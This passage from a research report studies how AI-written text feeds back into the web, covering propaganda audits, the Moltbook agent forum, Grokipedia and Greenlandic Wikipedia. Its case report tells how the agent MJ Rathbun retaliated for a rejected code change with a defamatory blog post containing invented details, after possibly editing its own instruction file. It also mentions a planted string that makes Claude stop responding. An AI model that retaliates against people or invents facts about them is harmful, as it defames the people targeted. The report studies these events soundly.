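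Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe the largest of these audits in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* Their system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reporting, and put them to five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about the Kremlin's narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network, but cited reliable news sources far more often. Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies got more alarming results mainly because they asked few questions.

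A rate of 70% in data voids is compatible with an overall rate below 10%. If models repeated a claim in 70% of answers about subjects in a data void and 3% of other answers, and one question in ten concerned such a subject, the overall rate would be 9.7%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often real users ask about such subjects. The example shows why an audit built around data voids can't estimate what a typical user sees, and why a broad average can hide a serious weakness on a few subjects.

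The topic of a question also affects the results more than its language does. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, a 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that questions about NATO or peace talks led to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. The study also linked the problem to data voids.

GDI tested whether blocking known sources would help by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the contested claim about as often in both conditions, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. One possible explanation is that other sites had already repeated the claims, in which case blocking the original publishers would come too late. To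 test that, GDI would need to trace the pages Claude read instead and find out whether people or AI systems wrote them.

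## Observations of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

Moltbook, a forum that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026, is the nearest thing to a natural test of whether AI systems would keep writing in response to one another if people stepped back. Audits of AI search can show that one AI system cites another's text, but not whether such exchanges would continue without people. Only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote on Moltbook, while people can only read. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that the forum grew from 149 agents to 27,269 within nine days.

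All four links of the loop can occur on Moltbook alone. An agent finds other agents' posts in the feed, may respond to them, and posts its own text for others to find.

### How agents joined and what made them post

To add an agent to Moltbook, its owner sets it up, usually with the open-source software OpenClaw, and claims it with a public message on X. OpenClaw wakes the agent on a timer called a heartbeat. Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), although Schlicht has described visits about every 30 minutes. On each visit the agent reads some of the feed, decides whether to post or comment, then goes dormant. Another agent can also wake it by mentioning it.

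An agent may carry information between visits in a memory file, but *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that these files typically don't hold a complete browsing history. Agents mostly came across each other through new posts. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post for the first time, the post had fewer than ten upvotes in 85.9% of cases.

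People can steer an agent without writing its posts. The owner describes the agent's personality and interests in a file called SOUL.md. Because such files determine what an agent believes and which topics it takes up, *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls the agents "not fully autonomous". Owners can also set rules about when to post, such as one in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) against starting a thread without something substantive to say. Moltbook's instruction file also suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day.

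An owner can tell their agent what to post. In Moltbook's first days, anyone could post as any agent because the site had left its database unsecured. The database showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. Moltbook later added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can have an AI system solve it.

### Short exchanges and repeated messages

In Moltbook's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of widely used templates, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026). *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days. The vast majority of comments responded directly to a post, though one chain of replies reached 31 levels.

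These counts allow a rough estimate of how many responses each post or comment drew. In Li's sample, 6.2% of comments responded to another comment and the rest responded to a post, so each comment drew about 0.06 replies on average. Posts in Holtz's sample drew about eight comments each. At Li's rate, those eight comments would draw about half a reply in total, and the exchange would then end unless an agent wrote a new post because of something it had read.

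Posts of that kind could raise the reproduction number, but none of these counts identifies them. An agent prompted by a timer may post regardless of how much the other agents have written.

Quick responses are also weak evidence of conversation. Half of first comments arrived within about 34 seconds of the post, according to Brach and colleagues. If the 16,419 agents that commented each visited once every four hours, more than one would arrive every second, so a new post could get a fast response even if no agent was following the discussion.

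Agents rarely returned each other's comments. Li puts the rate at about 1%, compared with 20 to 30% on human social networks. Li's figure is probably too low, because Li had only 11.6% of the comments from the period and would have missed many return comments. Holtz reports reciprocity of about 20% for the first few days. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) use a much larger collection and also find less back-and-forth on Moltbook than on Reddit in 2008, when Reddit first let users create their own communities.

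Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those in one of Li's counts, nearly all on 5 February. Li attributes them to a single person running scripts.

### Whether agents influenced one another

An agent that answers a post has presumably read it, but the post may not affect what the agent writes later. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for such effects by comparing the wording and meaning of agents' posts. It found that upvotes and comments had no measurable effect on agents' behaviour, and that agents changed less the more they posted, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. But Brach and colleagues cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which agents shifted towards the kinds of content that won upvotes.

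The evidence from shared vocabulary is also inconclusive. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) examined whether 20 of the site's sub-forums kept their characteristic words over time. All 20 showed some persistence, but none showed enough to rule out chance.

The best evidence of convergence comes from *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), which studied 30,076 regularly active agents. It measured how far apart texts were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. In a typical week, posts by the same agent were 0.49 apart, compared with 0.79 for posts by the same Reddit user. The distance between an agent's own posts fell by about 0.013 a week over its first four weeks. The distance between an agent's posts and the most similar posts by other agents fell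 by only 0.002 a week. Neither measure fell among Reddit users.

This resembles the narrowing in Graphite's simulation, but it doesn't show that agents were copying one another, since an agent that keeps rereading its own memory file could narrow in the same way. Agents also varied a lot around the average. Only 13% of those that Lai and colleagues followed for at least four weeks individually had a statistically clear decline.

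Some of the variety came from the agents' owners. In interviews, owners of the most distinctive agents described giving them unusual material, including slug biology and an invented religion. One advised other owners to "feed it something that is not about AI". In weeks when a sub-forum had more of these distinctive agents, the other agents' posts were slightly more varied. The distinctive agents may have influenced the others, or the same outside events could have affected all of them.

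### What the 54.8% figure counts

The Tsinghua University researcher Ning Li classified 54.8% of agents as human-influenced, based on the timing of their posts. This does not mean that people wrote 54.8% of the posts. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals irregular. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their average to get the coefficient of variation, which is zero when every interval is the same.

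| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Agents | Share of classified agents | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | Not classified | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The figure therefore counts agents, not posts, and excludes most agents on the site. It also doesn't distinguish a person who dictates a post from one who wakes the agent early and lets it choose what to write.

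The main weakness is that timers can produce irregular intervals too. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, but an outage stretches one of its ten intervals to 44 hours. The mean interval is then 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12, so the coefficient is 1.5. Unless the calculation excludes the outage, a fully automatic agent is classified as human-influenced. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts on a random fifth of its visits would score about 0.9, which is classified as "unclear".

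Missing posts would also make an agent's posting intervals look less regular. Li describes the collection of 226,938 posts as complete, but Brach and colleagues list another archive with 760,000 posts from almost the same two weeks.

Other studies confirm that an agent can act at irregular times without a person directing it. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents acted at irregular intervals, yet the typical gap between their actions was under four minutes. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes around the clock. *Autoreflection* (2026) says that very regular timing shows automation, but lists ordinary reasons why an automated agent might act irregularly, such as a mention from another agent, a laptop shutting down or an owner running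 out of paid model use.

Li had no set of posts known to come from people or from timers, so the error rate is unknown. The timing categories were unrelated to promotional language and to the characteristics of the owners' accounts. Li concludes that the three measures capture different kinds of human involvement, but the result would be the same if timing did not measure human involvement at all. The figure for human involvement could also be too low, because an agent that posts on a regular timer counts as autonomous even if its owner wrote detailed instructions for it.

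### Other evidence of human involvement

The evidence that people shaped the most famous posts is stronger. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The first post about "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans, came from an agent with irregular timing, which is weak evidence that a person was involved. But Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* points out that an owner who wants an agent to found a religion can write the details into SOUL.md.

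Brach and colleagues, citing Zhang and colleagues, report that activity also peaked during North American and European business hours. They take this as a sign that people often triggered the posts, but the same pattern would appear if many agents ran on computers that their owners switched off at night.

Owners' accounts suggest that they stay involved with their agents. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of agents whose posts differed from those of most others. Fifty had changed their agent's setup in the previous month of activity, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. These owners were unusually engaged, so the result can't be generalized to the whole forum. The site doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post, so nobody can directly calculate how much of its text came from humans.

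### When people stop and timers go off

No study has switched off the timers while leaving the forum open. The closest event was the shutdown from 31 January to 3 February, after the database leak. Li calls it a 44-hour outage, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. The site reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents.

Li treats the shutdown as a natural experiment that confirms the timing method, because 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. But Li also states that timer-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed posting before people did, which contradicts both the key reset and the claim that human-influenced agents returned first. The shutdown also removed the forum, so it cannot show what would happen if only the people left. It does show that agents depended on their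 owners to restore their access.

If people stopped prompting their Moltbook agents but left the timers on, the agents would keep posting for as long as their computers ran and someone paid for the models. An owner could forget about an agent that was still posting every day. But a timer is a standing instruction from a person, so in the minimal model the posts it triggers count toward e, not r.

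If the timers were also off, only mentions and replies could wake an agent. Li found that direct mentions accounted for just 0.8% of first contacts between agents, and that each comment led to about 0.06 replies. Activity would almost certainly die out after a few exchanges unless agents became far more responsive, so Moltbook is not self-sustaining by this test.

Di Ciocco and colleagues followed Moltbook until 31 July and collected 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments. Activity peaked in the second week. Posts then kept falling, while comments settled at a fairly steady level. Tens of thousands of agents were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more. On Reddit, both posts and comments rose over a period of the same length in 2008.

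Moltbook is still running, and Meta has owned it since March 2026. It listed about 2.9 million registered agents in June, but most have never posted. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo et al., 2026) covers more than 4 million posts, 19 million comments and about 185,000 active agents. Lai and colleagues had already counted 181,585 agents by mid-June. The two datasets differ, but the small increase suggests that few new agents have started posting since then.

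### Whether the posts reached other AI systems

For Moltbook to feed a wider loop, AI systems elsewhere would have to find its posts and use them. The posts are open to search engines, and crawlers can read them without logging in. Agents also link heavily to the forum itself. Brach and colleagues found 13,352 such links in their collection and warn that these could lead crawlers to gather more of the forum. They did not test whether any AI search service cites the posts, and the other large studies also looked only at the forum itself, so there is no good evidence either way.

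Brach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized language model, on Moltbook posts and then tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Its score fell from 36.6% to 18.7% after the heaviest training. The same amount of training on Reddit posts lowered the score to 21.4%, and after the lightest training the Reddit version scored slightly worse than the Moltbook version. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from training on unfiltered social media, whether people or AI agents wrote it.

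AI developers can now train models on Moltbook posts without collecting them from the forum. Researchers have published at least two large archives of the posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

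## Case report: the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Agents on Moltbook mostly wrote for other agents on the same site, but the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 wrote about a real person on a public website, where search engines could find the page. Shambaugh and several reporters followed events over the next few days closely enough to work out which steps a machine took and which a person took.

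### A rejected change and a retracted article

On 10 February, an agent running on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make matplotlib run faster. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up and had spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken, because the maintainers set aside easy tasks for new programmers to learn on. They also require every contribution to come with a human who understands the code. The agent's website identified it as an AI, so Shambaugh closed the pull request. The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.

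The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and the wider web for material, and its post accused him of prejudice and of rejecting the code because he felt threatened. Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online.

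Shambaugh told WTOP (*Are you ready for AI to defame you online*, 2026) that the attack was on the first page of Google results for his name a day later. AI search left out the blog that Liu and colleagues set up, but that blog competed with other sites on the same subject. Few pages compete for one programmer's name, and people arguing about the attack also linked to it.

Shambaugh published his own account on 12 February. The next day, the technology news site Ars Technica published Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, which attributed to his blog three passages he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could become part of "a persistent public record".

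Ars Technica took the article down later the same day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. On 15 February, Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed in *Editor’s Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took full responsibility and said his co-author had no part in the error. The site then dismissed him, as Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

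### Where the false quotations came from

Shambaugh first guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations because it could not read his blog, which blocks AI scrapers. Edwards gave a different explanation in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*. He said he had tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, but it would not process the post, which described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. Working with a fever and little sleep, he ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words.

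If that is right, ChatGPT had the real text in its input. The quotations fit this explanation, since they resemble points Shambaugh had made. Edwards's statement is the only account of how they got into the article, because Fisher's note does not include one.

A person gave ChatGPT a human reply to the attack, and ChatGPT paraphrased it, so the second falsehood did not come from the first.

| Event | Link in the loop | Who or what did it |
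|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the attack | AI writes | Machine, possibly at a person's direction |
| The attack goes online | Output enters the record | Machine, possibly with a person's approval |
| The attack reaches Google's first page | AI systems could now find it | Machine, probably helped by people's links |
| Shambaugh publishes a reply | None | Person |
| ChatGPT receives the reply | Replaces "AI finds" | Person |
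| ChatGPT paraphrases the reply | AI relies, AI writes | Machine |
| Ars Technica publishes the paraphrase as quotations | Output enters the record | People |
| Another AI system uses the attack or the quotations as evidence | AI finds, AI relies | Unknown |

Two AI systems had added falsehoods about the same man to the public record within three days. But errors can accumulate this way without any AI system reading another's output, and the known events do not complete the feedback loop.

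### The operator and the instruction file

Six days after the attack, an anonymous person came forward as the agent's operator. In the statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

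The agent set its own reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments. When it told the operator about a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", but left it running for another six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator apologizing "if" the experiment had personally harmed Shambaugh.

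The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and to champion free speech. It also told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and declared everything else "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It did not tell the agent to attack anyone and used none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

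However, the operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work. Even if nobody asked for this post, the agent was following a standing instruction to publish, much as a Moltbook agent does when a timer triggers it. In the minimal model, the attack is therefore closer to text that someone ordered than to text that arises from earlier AI text.

The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file, which the agent could edit itself. In a passage quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, the operator assumed that the file had changed after the agent joined Moltbook. If so, other agents' posts had altered the instructions that led to the attack, and the attack's publication on the public web completed one cycle of the feedback loop.

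The evidence for this is thin. The operator had a motive to blame outside influence, and one Hacker News reader called the explanation an excuse thought up afterwards. Earlier versions of the file could help settle the matter, but the operator published only one. Several misspelled lines, including "Your a scientific programming God!", suggest that a person wrote at least part of the file.

### Did the agent act alone?

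Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. These are personal estimates, not calculated probabilities.

Shambaugh's main evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. It worked continuously for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. It produced posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have researched and written them. Its prose had patterns typical of AI writing, while the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh thinks does not fit a person trying to cause trouble.

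The activity log makes it unlikely that a person did everything by hand, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack. In an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said the attack took only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. Choosing between his first two scenarios therefore depends largely on whether one believes an anonymous operator.

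For the third scenario, Shambaugh cited an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. This figure appears to be Li's 54.8%, which measures something else. Either way, little evidence supports the 5% estimate.

Several reporters and readers were more doubtful. Pixel Envy called it irresponsible to take such an extraordinary story at face value and thought someone desperate for attention might have staged it. 404 Media wrote to Shambaugh and to an address apparently linked to the agent, got no reply from either, and concluded that nobody could tell from public information whether the agent had acted alone. Edwards and Orland argued in the retracted article that a person must have directed the agent "somewhere along the chain". They were making a general point about how such agents work, and even a loosely worded personality file would count as this kind of direction.

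All of them wrote before the operator came forward, but sceptics found new arguments in the operator's statement. In a Hacker News discussion, one reader pointed out that it proved a person could have posted to the agent's blog at any time. Another thought the agent sounded so much like its operator that it was probably rephrasing the operator's remarks. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally. Profit was another possible motive, because someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off. Shambaugh thinks it more likely that unconnected opportunists created the coin.

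The sceptics mostly dispute who decided to attack Shambaugh, not whether a language model wrote the words. Shambaugh argues that this makes little difference to victims, since a person with a hundred agents could do the same deliberately. But the answer affects whether the loop can sustain itself. If the operator ordered the attack, it shows how easily a person can have AI text made on request. If the agent chose to write it, agents may sometimes add texts to the record that nobody specifically asked for, though one case cannot show how often.

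### What stopped the errors

Corrections can slow the loop by removing false texts from use sooner or by making other systems less likely to rely on them. In the minimal model, faster removal raises d, the rate at which texts drop out of use, and less reliance lowers r, the rate at which each text leads to new ones. If r is 0.6 and d is 0.5, R is 1.2 and the loop grows. Raising d to 0.75 lowers R to 0.8.

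Ars Technica's retraction worked in the first way, by removing the invented quotations from a widely read site within hours. The retraction came quickly because Shambaugh read the article and said publicly that the quotations were false. Ars Technica had not contacted him beforehand. Shambaugh sees the episode as an example of trust working as it should, because the publication had a reputation to protect and readers knew whom to hold responsible.

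But the retraction misled some readers, who took an early notice that the story "did not meet our standards" to mean that the agent had never attacked anyone. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the article and mark what was wrong with it. The invented quotations also remain in copies of the article, and a search engine that indexes a copy may not show the editor's note with it.

No editor could retract the attack itself, so Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a reply, which drew wide news coverage. Even so, about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The comments were not a random sample, but he noticed that people usually sided with the agent when someone had linked directly to the attack instead of to his post or the full GitHub discussion. An AI system that retrieves only the attack could be misled in the same way.

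His blog's block on AI scrapers made that more likely. After the attack, he tried to turn the block off but could not work out how.

Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account, and the Longterm Wiki stores a copy of the original code request. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* says the agent "allegedly" published the post, a qualification that many retellings omit. These records let readers check what happened, but they can also keep the accusations available to search engines.

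### A victim without an audience

Shambaugh calls himself a "uniquely well-prepared first target". He recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might hurt him. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers' sites and frozen his credit reports. In what appears to be his comment on Hacker News, he wrote that the episode had "completely upended" his life but would probably do no lasting damage, because he had responded quickly and the public had mostly supported him. He expects most people would fare much worse.

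Nobody has compared his case with that of a victim without an audience, but the planted-claim tests suggest what might happen. A search for someone with little online presence is a data void, so a single attack could make up much of an AI system's answer. A reply on a new personal blog might never appear. The victim might not find out about the attack until someone else searched for their name.

Obscurity would also offer some protection, because few people would link to an attack on someone they had never heard of, so it might rank poorly in search results. Shambaugh's reply spread the accusations to readers who would not otherwise have seen them. He accepted that risk because he could reach enough people with his own account of events, which someone with a small audience could not count on.

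How well a correction works also depends on the kind of accusation. Anyone can expose a false quotation by comparing it with the original post. But much of the attack speculated about Shambaugh's motives, and no document can prove that he did not feel threatened. In the Hacker News discussion, one reader asked whether the agent's post contained any false factual statement that would count as defamation. Shambaugh says it contained invented details, but even a version without them could have hurt him.

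### What AI systems repeat now

Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the dispute and found that their safety filters often ended the conversation. He thought the subject was too sensitive for them. Commenters on his blog suggested that Claude's conversations ended because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's models stop responding. Such a string would stop a model from reading the attack, but also from reading the discussion that corrects it.

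Some AI-written accounts of the case online repeat the correction accurately. One is in OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor. The entry's summary, which is marked as AI-generated, correctly reports that the quotations were fabricated and that the article was retracted.

Ember, another OpenClaw agent, directly answered Shambaugh's question about what another agent would think. It supported him in a comment that its owner published under his second post. It also wrote that neither falsehood could be traced to a responsible human, although Edwards soon accepted responsibility for the quotations. Ember was responding to Shambaugh's own post, so its support does not show what an agent would conclude if it found the attack first.

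Other accounts added new errors. Atoms' *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026), published on 14 February, reads as though a language model wrote it. It describes a blogger whose own AI assistant, "Sham", used his private notes to accuse him of plagiarism on his own blog. None of this happened. The name probably comes from the title of Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, so the software may have had access to the title but not the post. Shambaugh's first guess about the Ars Technica quotations may therefore be a better explanation for this article.

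The Atoms article also describes the real dispute, based on a Hacker News discussion, and quotes an AI that claims to be "code that learned to think, to feel, to care". If those are MJ Rathbun's words and a language model wrote the article, then a fragment of one AI system's text passed through another and returned to the web. The article does not repeat the agent's accusations against Shambaugh. The page listed zero reads, and there is no sign that another system has used it.

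The software company Mewayz published a marketing post that also seems to be AI-written. It borrows Shambaugh's headline and tells the story in the first person, but the automated system attacks the narrator's business, and the attack reaches Google's first page within 48 hours. An AI system that found both this post and Shambaugh's could count them as separate incidents.

Text from the attack is also still circulating. In September 2026, Cyber Magazine's *MJ Rathbun* (2026) reprinted part of the agent's speculation about Shambaugh's feelings as an example of misaligned behaviour. The magazine made clear that the agent was at fault, but a search system that extracts only a short passage could lose that context.

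None of these accounts presents the agent's accusations as true. But they are only a handful of pages, and they cannot show what a chatbot would tell someone who asked about Shambaugh today. Finding out would require asking several services repeatedly and recording the sources each one used.

Shambaugh feared that an employer's AI check would count the attack against him, but no public report documents this happening to him or anyone else. The experiments with AI screening tested how models judged CVs, not what they concluded from searching for an applicant online. On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias cited Shambaugh's case and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. Matias (2026) expects such cases to become more common. A harmful hiring check would be especially hard to document, because rejected applicants rarely learn what an employer's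 software found about them.

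## Case reports from encyclopedias, scholarship and courts

Readers usually trust an encyclopedia, a journal or a court order more than a blog, because somebody is supposed to have checked it. A false statement that passes such a check could spread further than the accusations against Shambaugh did. All three sources also keep dated records, which can show where AI text entered and who removed it.

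### An encyclopedia written by a model

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared 883,858 of the 885,279 articles available at launch with their Wikipedia equivalents. About 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical passages score 1, these articles averaged 0.90 against the Wikipedia versions, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

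*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) describes Grokipedia as a generative layer on top of Wikipedia, but Grokipedia rarely cites Wikipedia. Only 445 of its citations, about one in 100,000, are to Wikimedia sites. A chatbot that takes a sentence from Grokipedia may therefore be repeating a Wikipedia volunteer's work, although anyone counting the chatbot's citations would record an AI source.

Some articles differ much more. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 pairs of articles and found that a substantial subset diverged in style, sourcing and political leaning. At launch, sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's.

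Grok also makes mistakes of its own. The journalist Bill Adair found two Grokipedia entries about himself, one of which confused him with a baseball coach of the same name. He still credits the site with finding obscure facts that Wikipedia could learn from (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

### Grok as a source for Grok

Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,050 citations to conversations with the Grok chatbot that users of X had shared publicly. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one of these conversations for a claim about the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal. The conversation begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer contains the claim that later appeared in the article, and ends by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative".

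Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis", after a joke term for facts that become established through circular citation. It is the clearest documented case of the complete feedback loop on the public web. Grok wrote an answer that went online, then cited it in an article that other AI systems could find. It remains uncertain whether Grok relied on the conversation, since it could have taken the claim from elsewhere and added the conversation as a reference afterwards.

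The case does not suggest a high reproduction number. A person asked for the answer and shared it, and xAI would presumably have ordered an article on Verhofstadt anyway, so the conversation may have changed one sentence without adding any text. Citations of shared conversations were also rare, making up about one in 40,000 of the roughly 40 million citations that Triedman and Mantzarlis's percentages imply.

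Grok later began to edit the encyclopedia without waiting for readers. According to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center found that Grok had come to make more than three quarters of the suggested edits. It accepted two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. These rates don't suggest that Grok favoured its own edits, although they may have differed in quality from readers' edits.

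The topics of Grok's suggestions seemed to come from trending subjects and daily news on X. On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, it suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although they had mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion.

### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

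In January 2026 The Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. One answer repeated false details about the historian Richard Evans and his work as an expert witness in a libel trial. Evans had already complained publicly about errors in his Grokipedia entry. One company's model had therefore written false information that another company's model found and relied on, but the new answer went only to a reporter.

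Law's *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, published in March 2026, gives a much larger count from Ahrefs, which tracks AI answers to millions of prompts. Those answers cited Grokipedia 356,200 times and Wikipedia about 24.9 million times.

Whether Grokipedia gets a lot of AI citations depends on the comparison. Wikipedia had 70 times as many, but it also had an estimated 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines, so Grokipedia received about 23 times as many AI citations per search visit. Law describes Grokipedia as AI-generated content designed for AI consumption. But Grokipedia had 17% of the pages Ahrefs had crawled on the two sites and received only 1.4% of their combined AI citations. By the measure of amplification used for other AI text, the AI systems cited Wikipedia, which people write, disproportionately often.

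Most citations of Grokipedia came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, and few came from AI Overviews. In The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, Jim Yu of the analytics firm BrightEdge says that AI Overviews usually listed it alongside several other sources, whereas ChatGPT often cited it among the first. Many of the questions that led to these citations were obscure or highly specific, and planted claims also succeeded most often on such questions.

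Low search rankings limited Grokipedia's spread. Its average position in Google's results was about 41, compared with 12 for Wikipedia. In early February 2026, analysts reported a sharp drop in Grokipedia's visibility in Google's ordinary search results, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

### Three months without an edit

Grokipedia stopped changing in April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits across 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggestion after about 25 April. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the article text.

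Grok's own accounts had made 57.8% of all suggestions, but they stopped submitting them in stages between March and mid-April. People kept submitting about 216 a week. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision, including requests to record that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June.

People kept contributing while the AI system stopped, which is close to the opposite of a self-sustaining loop. DiResta and Robertson do not know why xAI's software stopped, but the episode shows that a model making most of the edits still depended on a company to keep it running. Editing has since resumed, and IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a redesigned version released around 1 October.

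Other AI systems could keep citing the articles while they were frozen. The public edit log was also an unreliable record of their edits. After a mass rewrite on 14 March, many accepted suggestions were relabeled "rejected" in the log because the passages they referred to could no longer be found. Nine of ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. A researcher using the log to trace which text had led to which would get wrong answers.

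The site's readership is also uncertain. Its counter shows 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama, but the traffic firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the entire site in June. Automated visits or a faulty counter could explain the gap.

### Machine translation in the Greenlandic Wikipedia

In 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions agreed to close the one in Greenlandic, a language with about 60,000 speakers. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language".

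People who did not speak Greenlandic had pasted in much of the text on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. One article gave Canada a population of 41, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. A reader who knew no Greenlandic could have caught that mistake, but only a speaker could notice an invented word or a broken sentence.

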